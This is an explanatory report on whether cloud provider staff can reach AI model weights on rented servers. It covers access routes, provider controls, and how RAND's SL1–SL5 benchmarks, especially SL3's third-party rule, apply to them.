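# Cloud Provider Staff Access and the RAND Security Levels for AI Model Weights

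## Model weights on rented computers and the five RAND security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model has billions of weights or more, which, together with its fixed architecture, determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable of their time, mostly keep the weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Many of these companies keep the weights on computers rented from a cloud provider, either a hyperscaler such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a GPU cloud, which mainly rents out AI accelerators. The provider's employees and contractors run, repair and update those computers, so some of them may be able to reach the weights, depending on how the provider has built its systems.

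In 2024 RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the protection should stop. Cloud provider staff are hard to place on this scale because they do not work for the developer but may have more access to its machines than most of its own employees do. Careful readers of RAND's text can reasonably disagree about whether a given level requires a developer to deny them access.

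### Why a copy is enough

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, along with the data collection and research behind it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that set out the five security levels, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The report put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The architecture is far smaller than the weights and known to more people, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

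*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, considers the theft of research know-how, such as a training recipe. A stolen recipe is valuable only to a thief who also has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability".

When customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), every query passes through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, log them and close accounts. A thief running a private copy avoids these controls and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer also cannot take the copy back. Nevo and colleagues count one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cite press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

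Developers sometimes present the API itself as the protection. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a developer, whose technology partner is Microsoft, as saying it offers API access so that "the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". An API protects the weights from customers, but not from the people who administer the machine behind it.

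The size of frontier weights gives defenders only limited protection. The weights run to terabytes, which makes a copy in transit easier to notice, but a server with an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second network port can send a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

### Why the weights must sit decrypted

Encryption protects model weights well while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but it stops protecting them when the model runs. To produce each token, an accelerator multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by the weights, layer after layer. The weights must be decrypted for this step, because multiplying by encrypted weights on the accelerator's ordinary circuits would yield noise.

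To start up a model, a server fetches the encrypted weights from storage and a key from a key management system. It decrypts the weights, usually in its main memory, and copies them across an internal connection into the accelerators' memory. The weights stay there for as long as the server answers queries, which can be days or weeks, because reloading terabytes for every request would make the service unusable. A large model takes up several accelerators, so each chip's memory holds only a share of the weights. A busy service also runs many complete copies of the model at once.

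Computing directly on encrypted numbers is possible, but it is too slow for serving a frontier model. The practical alternative is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the decrypted data inside a protected area that the machine's administrator cannot read. Without it, anyone who can intercept the key or read the server's memory while the model runs can read the weights, however good the disk encryption is.

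RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public API service, and installation on another organisation's premises. In all five, some machine has to hold usable weights in memory.

### Who controls each layer of the server

A rented AI server is a stack of layers, and the customer usually controls only the upper part.

The lowest layer of access is the building, which the provider either owns or leases space in. Guards working for the provider or its landlord decide who enters. Technicians replace failed drives, boards and accelerators. A thief gains little by removing an encrypted drive but could gain much more by attaching a device to a running machine.

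A server's circuit board contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own processor and network connection that keeps working when the main machine is off. Providers need it to manage thousands of servers without sending a technician to each one. Anyone who logs in to the controller can typically restart the server, watch its screen, start it from a different disk image and load new firmware.

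Firmware is code stored on the board and its components that runs before any operating system. It prepares the memory and chooses what software starts. Board and chip makers write most of it, but the provider decides which version runs and when to change it. Tampered firmware is serious because it can survive a complete reinstallation of all the software that runs on top of it.

Above the firmware, the provider runs a host operating system or a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and allocates memory to each. The host is the physical server together with this software. Root access means full administrative control of an operating system, including its memory and files. A staff member with root access to an ordinary host can copy the memory of a customer's virtual machine while it runs, and the customer's software cannot reliably detect this.

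The top layer is the customer's system, which includes its operating system, the software for running the model, passwords and logs. The developer has root here too, but on a machine that the layer below simulates. Most of a developer's own security work happens at this level, and a person with root on the host can bypass it from the layer below.

Accelerators are a partly separate case because they have their own memory, which holds the weights for most of the time they are in use, and their own firmware, which the chip's maker writes and signs. The cloud provider installs and updates the accelerators and assigns them to customers. Hyperscalers that design their own accelerators are both maker and provider.

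This division depends on the kind of rental. A customer who rents a whole physical server ("bare metal") may have root on the machine's only operating system, with no hypervisor underneath. The provider still controls the building, the management controller and the firmware, which is enough to take over the machine at the next restart. In a managed cluster, the provider keeps root on the operating system, and the customer supplies packaged programs that run under it. A provider's promise that "the customer has root" therefore doesn't show that the provider is locked out. The customer also needs to know who controls every layer below its own, because control of a lower layer generally brings control of the ones above unless the hardware prevents it.

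### Five attackers and five levels

RAND bases its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, on five grades of attackers' operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, with one level for each grade. Nevo and colleagues define the grades by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and by the infrastructure and access it starts with. Each grade includes the capacities of the grades before it.

| Grade | An operation comparable to | Whose operations this includes | The matching security level |
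|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise; several days; up to $1,000; no infrastructure or access beforehand | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000; personal hacking infrastructure, no access beforehand | Many individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
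| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major infrastructure, no access beforehand. Also insiders, with far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence; a year; up to $10 million; vast infrastructure and state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies; the top states can run over 100 such operations a year | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
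| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years; up to $1 billion; access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

The levels are cumulative. Each has a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for meeting the level's goal. The benchmarks for SL2 through SL5 each start by requiring every control from the levels below. A system that has some SL4 hardware but lacks a basic SL2 control therefore does not reach SL2.

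The wording of the goals loosens at the top. SL5 promises only a plausible claim, and only about most operations.

OC3 matters most for provider staff because it is the first category to include insiders. RAND describes these as insider threats "within the organization" and gives a senior member of the developer's research team as an example. An administrator at the provider is not within the developer's organization in that sense, but does not fit OC1 or OC2 either, because both definitions rule out any prior access to the organization. Nevo and colleagues also address their measures to AI developers, so they cover what a provider must do about its own staff mostly through what a developer should demand.

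Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's definitions of the five security levels in 2026. They renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security levels", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research know-how.

### How RAND built the scale

The evidence is mostly expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, according to their methodology chapter (their conclusion says 31). Six were government national security personnel, six were prominent figures in the information security industry, and eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies. Another six held other senior posts at such companies, four were independent AI experts who had worked at them, and two specialised in insider threats. The breakdown has no separate category for cloud provider staff, though some of the industry experts may have come from cloud providers.

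The team used the literature and the interviews to list 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to military seizure of the site. It found real cases or close analogues for nearly all of them. The experts then helped to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The team assumed that the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, and that if a vector was about defeating a particular defence, that defence was in place. "Success" means a real step towards the weights, which may fall well short of obtaining them.

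Nevo and colleagues used the scores to help assign measures to security levels. A measure against a given vector generally goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, "vendors with access to information", a vector relevant to cloud providers, scores 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from OC1 to OC5, so defences against it start at SL3. Evading physical access controls scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so defences against it start at SL4. Nevo and colleagues also considered how measures interact and how many independent layers of defence a system needs, and they revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment.

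The rule allows some risk by design. An attack with a one-in-five chance of success can still score 1, and so require no defence at that level. Each score covers a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of a success grows over many operations. Five independent attempts at 20 per cent each have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success.

### How much weight the levels can bear

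Nevo and colleagues offer the benchmarks for calibration, to inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. They say the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so no one can be certified at SL3. A claim that a cloud "meets SL4" is therefore an argument about how well its design fits the SL4 benchmarks and their purpose.

The argument is better supported at the lower security levels, because the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their views on feasibility also differed most for attacks through supply chains, physical access and human intelligence, which are the routes that involve a provider's staff. The published scores for these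 routes are the middle of a wide range, and some may rest on few opinions because most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors.

The numbers are also rough in smaller ways. The number of vectors out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states is eight in the report's text, about a dozen in its summary, and nine according to the published scores. These discrepancies hardly matter for setting priorities, but they suggest that nobody should rely much on the difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2.

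Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign state acting in secret. Nevo and colleagues note that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power within its borders. A provider with staff or data centres in such a country exposes its customers to that problem.

The feasibility scores are estimates as of 2024, as are the judgements about what defenders can build. At that time, Nevo and colleagues held that reaching SL5 was not possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models and holds that they can be built today with proven technology. Unlike the general-purpose servers that developers rent by the hour, these facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response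 and pilot projects.

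## What it means to remove a provider's access

Removing operator access means designing hosts so that the provider's staff have no technical means to log in or read customer data. Providers often use similar language for weaker arrangements, such as a rule against looking at customer data or a login that works only after someone approves it. To judge a provider's claim, a developer needs to know which routes to its data the restriction covers and how strong it is on each. Most of the public evidence comes from the providers' own descriptions of their systems.

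### Six routes to a customer's data

The most direct route is to log in to the host. Administrators usually do this with SSH, which opens a command line, or shell, on a remote machine. According to Google, someone with a shell on a production service could change how a running program behaves, steal credentials, or use them to keep long-term access. Engineers mostly want shells so they can debug faults and recover from disasters, when higher-level tools may not work.

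Staff can also act on a host without logging in, through management interfaces. The provider's management software sends each host commands to start, stop or configure virtual machines. How much a person can learn this way depends on which commands the interface accepts. A command that returns the contents of memory is as useful to a thief as a login, while a restart command reveals nothing about the weights.

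The baseboard management controller is a third route, because whoever controls it can load new firmware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites research on taking over controllers remotely through insecure interfaces and moving from there to the host. If a provider deletes every login account on the host but leaves the controllers open to its administrators, those administrators can still get into the host.

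Encrypted weights are useful only to someone who can use the key. Microsoft says its data center technicians handle encrypted disks but have no access to the keys. By default, however, Microsoft's services generate and store those keys. Customers can manage their keys themselves, and Google lets them keep keys in a system outside its infrastructure. Either arrangement protects stored copies better than it protects the decrypted weights of a running model.

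The remaining routes are releasing the firmware and host software that determine what the host does, and physically handling the machine. Physical contact is routine in AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians often have a good reason to be at the racks.

A restriction can be strong on one route of access and absent on another. For example, Oracle lets some customers control when its staff connect to their systems, but this control applies to staff shell access and not to automated tools (Oracle, 2026).

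### Rules and logging

The weakest restriction leaves staff with standing access, forbids them to misuse it, and records what they do. A dishonest employee can still use that access to copy the weights. The log may help identify the employee afterwards, but the developer can't recover the copy.

Real-time monitoring is only somewhat better. Google built a central system that records SSH use and feeds the commands into software that looks for malicious behavior. But Google describes detection as "inherently reactive" and vulnerable to evasion, and it later removed shell access for most staff. An alert also has to prompt action within minutes to stop a copy of the weights from leaving.

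A customer can check the contract, an outside auditor's report and sometimes a log of staff access, though such logs have gaps. Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the cases in which Google leaves staff access out of its customer-facing log, including when the law forbids it to notify the customer. The provider also writes the log itself, so the customer cannot independently check whether it is complete.

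### Temporary access on approval

Under a stronger arrangement, no employee has standing access. An engineer must request access for a stated purpose and a limited time, and another person must approve the request. When the system enforces that approval, the arrangement is called multiparty authorization. At Google, such grants typically last less than a day. Google also routes much of its maintenance through "safe proxies", programs that run only a fixed set of commands on an engineer's behalf and require a second person's approval for the risky ones.

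Some providers let the customer approve or reject staff requests for access. With Customer Lockbox, an optional service for Microsoft's Azure cloud, a request for direct access to customer data goes to the customer's administrators, who can read the related support ticket. The request expires if nobody answers within four days.

Once access requires approval, a dishonest employee needs a plausible reason and an approver who believes it. Customer faults often provide the reason. The approver judges the request but usually can't predict everything the engineer will do once connected. An engineer who gets a root shell to repair a storage fault may also be able to read memory. Limiting engineers to a short list of permitted commands therefore protects the weights much better than approving a shell.

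A customer can use its own record of approvals to check staff access only if the provider always has to ask. Microsoft doesn't send Lockbox requests in emergencies, when an engineer comes across customer data by accident while troubleshooting, or when it receives an external legal demand for the data. According to Google's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google may automatically approve its own requests to deal with urgent outages. Customers can prevent this by configuring the service to accept only approvals signed with their own key.

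### No login mechanism

A provider can also build hosts without any account, shell or maintenance command that would expose customer data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) claims to have done this for servers based on its Nitro System. AWS says even its most privileged operators can use only a limited set of logged maintenance commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

Without this access, AWS can't debug some rare faults on the machine where they occur, and has to work with the customer to reproduce them on separate test hardware. Google is more doubtful about removing access completely, which it argues "might not be a viable strategy" for teams that have to keep services running. But restricting human access can also make services more reliable. Google estimates that about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated could have been prevented or mitigated by its policy of making changes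 through automation, pre-checked software or an audited emergency procedure.

On a host of this kind, a dishonest employee with a maintenance role may be able to interrupt the developer's work but not read the weights. To read them, the employee would have to change the host's software, tamper with the hardware or exploit a design flaw.

The restriction is stronger than the customer's evidence for it, because it is hard to show that an access mechanism doesn't exist. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) cites service terms that make the operator restrictions contractual, as well as an outside review. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) presents that review, which AWS engaged the security firm NCC Group to carry out in late 2022. The reviewers found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims "as a matter of design" (quoted by AWS). The review is useful evidence about the architecture,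 but it can't establish what software a particular server is running today.

### Encryption that holds against the host

The strongest restriction is confidential computing, which treats the host as untrusted. A dishonest employee with root access can still stop the machine or observe how much data moves and when, but would need to exploit a flaw in the protection or attack the chip to read the weights.

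Attestation also gives the customer better evidence of which software is running. The hardware produces a signed statement identifying the software, and the customer's key server can check this statement before it releases the key that decrypts the weights. The customer then relies on the chip's maker more than on the provider, although these are the same company when a hyperscaler designs its own chips.

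Only the no-login design fully meets the definition of operator access removal, because it removes the means both to log in and to read customer data. Encryption against the host may meet only the second part of the definition, since it prevents staff from reading the weights but may leave them with a working root login. Temporary access on approval is not removal, however strict it is, because the means of access remain and the protection depends on when people use them.

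### An emergency login kept in reserve

Google doesn't allow most of its staff to open a shell on production machines. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can get one with a colleague's approval. Google waives the approval requirement only for lockouts, when staff can't get in by the normal means. It keeps the SSH keys for lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript of each session.

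A host with such a key doesn't meet the definition of operator access removal, since someone at the provider has a technical means to log in. Strictly, the lockout exception should be classed with rules and logging, because one person can use it without approval. It is still much safer than a standing login if few people can reach the key and nobody can take it out unnoticed. A provider could remove most of the remaining risk by making the host erase customers' memory and keys before it accepts an emergency login.

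Emergencies also weaken approval systems. For its more sensitive services, Google requires staff to cite an ongoing production emergency when they request access. An employee who can cause an outage, or is willing to wait for one, can meet that condition. During an outage, Google's engineers can reach customer data without the customer's approval. They still can't bypass the list of people allowed to access it, and the system logs what they do. A developer should ask a provider what its staff can do during an emergency as well as in normal operation.

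### A technician who swaps a failed accelerator

A technician who replaces a failed accelerator needs no login. The failed part is probably worth little to a thief, because its memory held only a share of the weights and loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The greater danger is that the technician might leave something behind, such as a replacement part with altered firmware or a small device attached to the board.

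Google plans for an insider who already has permission to be on the data center floor. It treats the area from arm's length of a machine to the software running on it as a separate space to defend. It opens secure rack enclosures only to staff with a valid reason, and only for a limited time. Its machines can react defensively to unexpected physical changes. They also go through integrity checks at start-up, and Google says that only machines running the intended software and firmware can get the credentials they need to communicate on its production network.

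A provider can remove operator access and still repair hardware if it clears the weights and keys from a server before anyone touches it, and if the repaired server passes an integrity check before receiving them again. Otherwise, staff without logins can still use physical access to get at the weights and keys. These conditions are easier to meet in a planned repair than when a technician opens the wrong rack, or opens the right rack and there is a live machine beside the failed one.

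### An engineer who can sign host firmware

Hosts accept the firmware or hypervisor code that an authorized engineer signs, though that engineer may never see customer data or have an account on any production machine. A new version could contain a function that copies memory, and once it was installed, any statement that no such function exists would be false. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS can replace the whole running hypervisor with almost no noticeable effect on customers' virtual machines.

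The main defence is to ensure that nobody can release software alone. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes such a system for software on Borg, which manages Google's clusters of machines. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most code. An isolated system builds the program and signs a record of the source it used, and Borg does not start programs that break the service's policy. In an emergency, a developer can override this restriction by giving a reason. Google's security team gets a notification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, but the unreviewed program can run in the meantime.

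This route may also bypass customer-facing logs. Google's logs omit access by its standard automated systems, on the grounds that several people have reviewed the code. If an engineer got a malicious change past the reviewers, the altered system could presumably read customer data without the access appearing in the customer's log.

A design with no staff login removes the provider's access only if the release process also prevents any one person from putting a login back. Attestation, a signed statement of what software is running, can help if it covers the host's software and the customer knows which versions to trust. The customer needs to check which layer the statement covers, because proof of what runs inside its own virtual machine doesn't by itself identify the host software underneath.

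### An interface that can move or snapshot a running machine

Many virtualization systems can move a running virtual machine to another host, for instance to empty a server before maintenance, by copying its memory across the network. A snapshot saves the same memory to a file. Both produce a copy of everything the machine had in memory, which can include decrypted weights, and neither requires anyone to log in to the machine. The accelerators' separate memory complicates the process, but the weights usually pass through main memory first.

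Oracle groups "Data Access / VM Control" in a single category of staff privileges, which is sensible because control over a virtual machine can easily turn into access to its data. Whether an interface for moving or snapshotting a virtual machine gives staff that access depends on where the copy goes and who can read it. If the software encrypts the copy with a key that staff can't use, and sends it only to another host with the same restrictions, the operator can move the data but can't read it. If the operator can choose any destination, or can open the snapshot file, the interface gives effectively the same access as a login, even if the provider authenticates and logs every command, as good providers do.

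### What removal leaves in place

Removing operator access affects only the provider's side. The developer's own engineers keep whatever access the developer has given them, including root on its virtual machines. Guo and Tomlinson warn that trusted employees, contractors or administrators in AI data centers could abuse their access. That description fits the developer's staff as well as the provider's. They also count autonomous AI agents as insiders.

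A thief with a stolen customer credential has the customer's permissions. The storage service will decrypt the weights for an account that has the right to read them, no matter who is using it. Keys that the customer manages don't help if the stolen account can use them. The thief can also use features intended for customers, such as the interactive console that AWS lets customers open on their own machines for troubleshooting.

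Developers can also restore the provider's access. If a customer gives a Google employee access through the customer's own permission settings, Google records the employee's activity in the customer's ordinary audit log, but only if the customer has turned that log on. In Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a subscription's owner can approve requests for access to its resources, so a thief who has taken over the owner's account could approve them too.

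Some of the same technology can restrict the developer's own staff. Wilson lists a customer's administrators among the people a protected environment could exclude. A developer could set its key server to release the key to the weights only to attested software that has no function for exporting the weights. A stolen password to an ordinary account would then not be enough to steal the weights, but a thief who controlled the account that sets the release rule could change the rule.

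## What each RAND level asks about provider staff

Appendix B of RAND's 2024 report sets out the measures for each security level. It does not mention a provider's administrators logging in to the host. The measures that affect them appear under headings such as physical security, access control and supply chain, and the reader has to work out what each would mean for someone who runs the machine underneath the developer's system.

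Storing the weights with an ordinary cloud provider helps a developer comply with SL1 and SL2, but RAND doubts that an ordinary cloud service can comply with SL4. SL3 is the hardest to interpret, mainly because of one sentence about third parties.

### SL1 and SL2: the provider as protection

At SL1, RAND expects a developer to keep its weights mainly with standard cloud providers, because their data centers have guards and other measures against unauthorized entry. It treats rented machines as internal to the developer. Under the heading "Sensitive data remain internal", it expects employees to keep sensitive information on the organization's "devices, networks, and cloud instances".

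The other SL1 measures for weights are basic: encryption in storage and over untrusted networks, access limited to relevant groups of employees, and a log of which account opened the weights and when. None does much to protect the weights from provider staff. An administrator who reads a customer's memory from the host doesn't use any of the customer's accounts, so the log wouldn't record the access.

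SL2 adds stronger encryption, with the keys in a key management system. It also requires guarded data centers that only authorized people can enter, and RAND says a standard cloud provider's data centers satisfy this requirement. The developer's security team must review every new vendor and supplier, and their standards must meet the developer's requirements. That review is the first measure that could affect the provider's staff, but RAND doesn't say what the team should look for.

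Another SL2 measure limits "sensitive interactions" to relevant employees, and RAND's definition includes access to any code that can reach the weights. RAND must mean the developer's own code, because it accepts ordinary clouds at SL2. Taken literally, the definition would also cover the hypervisor, which the provider's engineers maintain. The measure would then exclude provider staff, and no ordinary cloud could comply.

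RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A system can therefore meet SL2 even if provider staff have standing root access, but that access remains a danger to the weights.

### SL3: separate networks and machines

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND advises developers at this level to assume that attackers have unexpected access. Several of the measures limit where the weights can be.

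If the weights are in a cloud, they must be on a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND gives the example "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS". GovCloud is a set of separate AWS regions for US government agencies and companies with similar security needs. The machines that hold the weights must not run less secure work, including any work for other organizations. The same applies to machines that hold encryption keys, which may rule out a key management service that runs on hardware shared among customers.

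These measures protect a developer from the provider's other customers but do little to protect it from the provider's own staff, since an administrator can log in to a dedicated machine as easily as to a shared one.

The physical measures are also stricter at SL3. Every route from a public space to the servers must pass at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints. Guards should sweep the premises often for intruders, for instance every hour, and someone should search regularly for unauthorized devices. RAND wants the developer or a high-end security firm to handle physical security, "as opposed to" the building's owner. Taken literally, this would disqualify a hyperscaler that guards its own buildings. RAND was presumably thinking of a landlord's guards, and the wording suggests it didn't check whether every measure fits a cloud provider.

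### SL3: no direct reading of the weights

At SL3, RAND forbids even authorized users to read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. People who work with the weights must go through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three kinds:

- Functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that takes in text and returns only the model's output.
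- A secure environment in which researchers can run any code they like, but which returns very little data, for example less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
- An isolated computer or network, on which engineers can work freely but from which no data can leave electronically, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND's example of a limited-output environment is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract a terabyte. An administrator with root on an ordinary host faces no such limit and could send the same amount in minutes.

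RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, fail this measure because they give full access to the weights. If the measure applies to provider staff, a root shell on the host fails for the same reason.

### SL3: caps on people

RAND also caps the number of people with each type of access. At most 100 may run arbitrary code in the limited-output environment, 50 may have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 may have access that lets them copy the weights. Each copy of the full weights needs separate approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Members of the public who use the model through its API don't count towards the caps.

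RAND's caps on access are better read as orders of magnitude. For the limited-output environment, RAND suggests a limit of 50 accounts, half the number of people it allows elsewhere, but doesn't say whether the groups may overlap. Its experts also disagreed about headcount. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

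If the caps include provider staff, an administrator with root on a host that runs the model belongs in the group of 20, because root is enough to copy the weights. So does an operator who can snapshot a running virtual machine and open the file. An engineer who can release host software without anyone else's approval arguably belongs there too. A large provider could exceed the cap with its on-call administrators alone, and the developer would know only if the provider disclosed the number. But a provider could comply by limiting root on the developer's machines to a handful of named people, who could still copy the weights.

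RAND says no one should have persistent access, and suggests permissions that lapse unless someone renews them. This rules out a standing root login but may allow a temporary login granted on approval. RAND also requires multiparty authorization for updates to sensitive code, and calls it critical that nobody can bypass this requirement, whether by forcing a submission or editing files directly. If sensitive code includes the host's software, this excludes emergency overrides like the one in Google's Borg system.

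Experts interviewed by RAND described "break glass" access, which lets certain people, such as operations or legal staff, reach sensitive information in an emergency or for compliance. RAND was particularly worried about this access because it bypasses many defences at once, and because some of the departments that have it are not technically skilled.

### SL3: suppliers as secure as the developer

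The SL3 measure that fits cloud providers most closely covers the supply chain. RAND says any supplier "whose employees, code, or services could access" sensitive material, including model weights, must have security commensurate with the developer's own, and the developer must validate this.

Under this measure, a developer could ask a provider for extensive checks on its staff. At SL3, RAND wants employees with access to the weights to go through extensive screening every six months, and an elite outside team to test the system using an employee's credentials to see what a dishonest insider could do. A provider with comparable security would screen its administrators as carefully and let a testing team start from an administrator's account.

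How strictly to apply the measure is less clear. "Commensurate" could mean that provider staff must follow the same rules as the developer's employees, including the ban on reading weights directly. It could also mean that the provider's security must be about as good as the developer's overall. A provider with strong audits and careful hiring might then pass even though its administrators have root access.

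### Is the provider a third party?

Directly after the caps on the number of people with access, RAND writes: "No third-party service has access to the weights." RAND doesn't define "third-party service." If the term includes cloud providers, SL3 requires a developer to prevent the provider's staff from accessing the weights. If it covers only the outside tools and contractors that a developer chooses to connect to its weights, the supplier measure applies to the provider instead.

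There is a good case for including the provider, since it is a separate company that sells a service. RAND describes the targets of supply chain attacks as "third-party suppliers" and lists a breach of Microsoft's Azure cloud as an example. The purpose of SL3 also supports this reading, because it would be strange to let only 20 of the developer's employees make copies, with an executive approving each one, while an unknown number of people at another company could make copies without asking.

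RAND accepts cloud hosting at SL3, although a cloud provider always has the weights on its machines. This is consistent with keeping provider staff from reading the weights, because a company can hold a machine without being able to read what is on it. In one of RAND's five settings, the model runs on another organization's premises, so that organization physically possesses the weights. If such a system can ever reach SL3, "access" has to mean more than possession. A provider could then host the weights at SL3 as long as its staff had no way to read them.

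There is also a good case against including the provider. RAND put the sentence in a list of rules for people who work with the weights and left it out of its summary table for SL3, where a rule excluding every cloud whose staff have root access would surely belong. A stronger objection is that RAND's supplier measure sets security requirements for suppliers whose employees could access the weights, which would be odd if SL3 already forbade that access. A defender of the broader reading could reply that "could access" refers to suppliers who might get in through a flaw, and that a second safeguard is useful.

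The order in which RAND introduces its measures is weaker evidence that SL3 does not require providers to prevent a host's administrator from reading the weights. RAND first requires confidential computing at SL4, and only "when available", because the technology was not ready for production on GPUs in mid-2024. If SL3 already required this protection, RAND would seem to be requiring it one level before the technology that provides it. But a provider can also keep administrators from reading the weights by building hosts without a staff login, and AWS was already claiming to have done so.

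RAND accepts GovCloud at SL3 but rejects standard AWS. This example is weak evidence about how RAND treats provider staff, because RAND was evidently comparing networks. AWS is a separate company from the customer in both cases. Limits on staff access to customer data don't explain the difference either, since AWS makes the same claim about operator access for the Nitro servers in standard AWS.

RAND probably wasn't thinking of the host's operator when it wrote the sentence. Its examples of vendors with access to information include the code-hosting service GitHub, security tools, consultants who configure servers and experts who manage cloud spending. None of these is the company that runs the servers. It would also be a mistake to read one sentence of the benchmark as strictly as a statute, because RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights describes the extended framework as "intentionally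 descriptive rather than prescriptive". A later standard could settle the question, and the agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) includes a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard".

### When the disagreement changes the result

Even if the provider isn't a third party, the supplier measure may still require its staff to follow the developer's rules. The table compares three readings of SL3. "Passes" means that provider staff have acceptable access. It doesn't cover the rest of the system.

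| What provider staff can do | The provider is a third party | Provider staff follow the developer's rules | The provider needs comparable security overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as root at any time, under a policy and a log | Fails | Fails | May pass |
| Get a temporary root shell, with approval, while the weights are in memory | Fails | Fails, because they can read the weights directly | May pass |
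| Use a repair tool that returns small, strictly limited amounts of memory | Fails if the memory may contain weights | May pass, if few people can use it | May pass |
| Use only commands that never expose customer data | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The two stricter readings give different results only for the repair tool, which is an unusual case. They differ more significantly from the loosest reading, under which a well-run provider could keep root access to the weights.

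The loosest reading is the hardest to defend because RAND says that investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. Its example is a system that is secure except for an extra, less protected copy of the weights. Root access to a running host is a similar gap. Good hiring and regular audits make an administrator less likely to misuse this access, but they don't stop one who tries to.

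At SL3, RAND also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If a developer's access controls and output limits both run inside virtual machines on the same host, they may be two layers against an outside hacker, but an administrator with root on the host can get around both at once. Whether the layers are independent depends on the developer's whole system, so this measure can't be used to score a host design by itself.

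A developer aiming for SL3 should therefore plan to keep provider staff from reading the weights, even though RAND never says so explicitly. An emergency login may still be acceptable if the host first erases the weights and keys.

### SL4: a separate room

At SL4, RAND requires developers to store weights only in "protected setups" that are physically separate from the outside world. A setup can be a single device or a whole data center. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, though "a more boutique service" might.

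It also says that a cloud isn't secure enough unless the developer's hardware has at least a separate room. Electronic equipment gives off signals that a nearby device might eavesdrop on, so the machines that hold weights must not share a room with untrusted ones. A separate room also makes it possible to control which of the provider's technicians can get near the machines.

RAND is much stricter about third parties at this level, where they are "never allowed access to weights or the protected setup". This seems to conflict with its suggestion that a boutique cloud service might qualify. One solution would be for the provider to supply only the building, power, cooling and outer guards, while the developer's own employees did all the work inside the room.

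The alternative is to treat vetted provider employees as part of the developer's team. They would need the same checks as the developer's own staff, which at SL4 include a reliability program comparable to the one for US personnel who work with nuclear weapons. This is harder to reconcile with "never", because a technician from another company who enters the room is clearly a third party at the protected setup. Neither arrangement allows provider staff to have ordinary root access.

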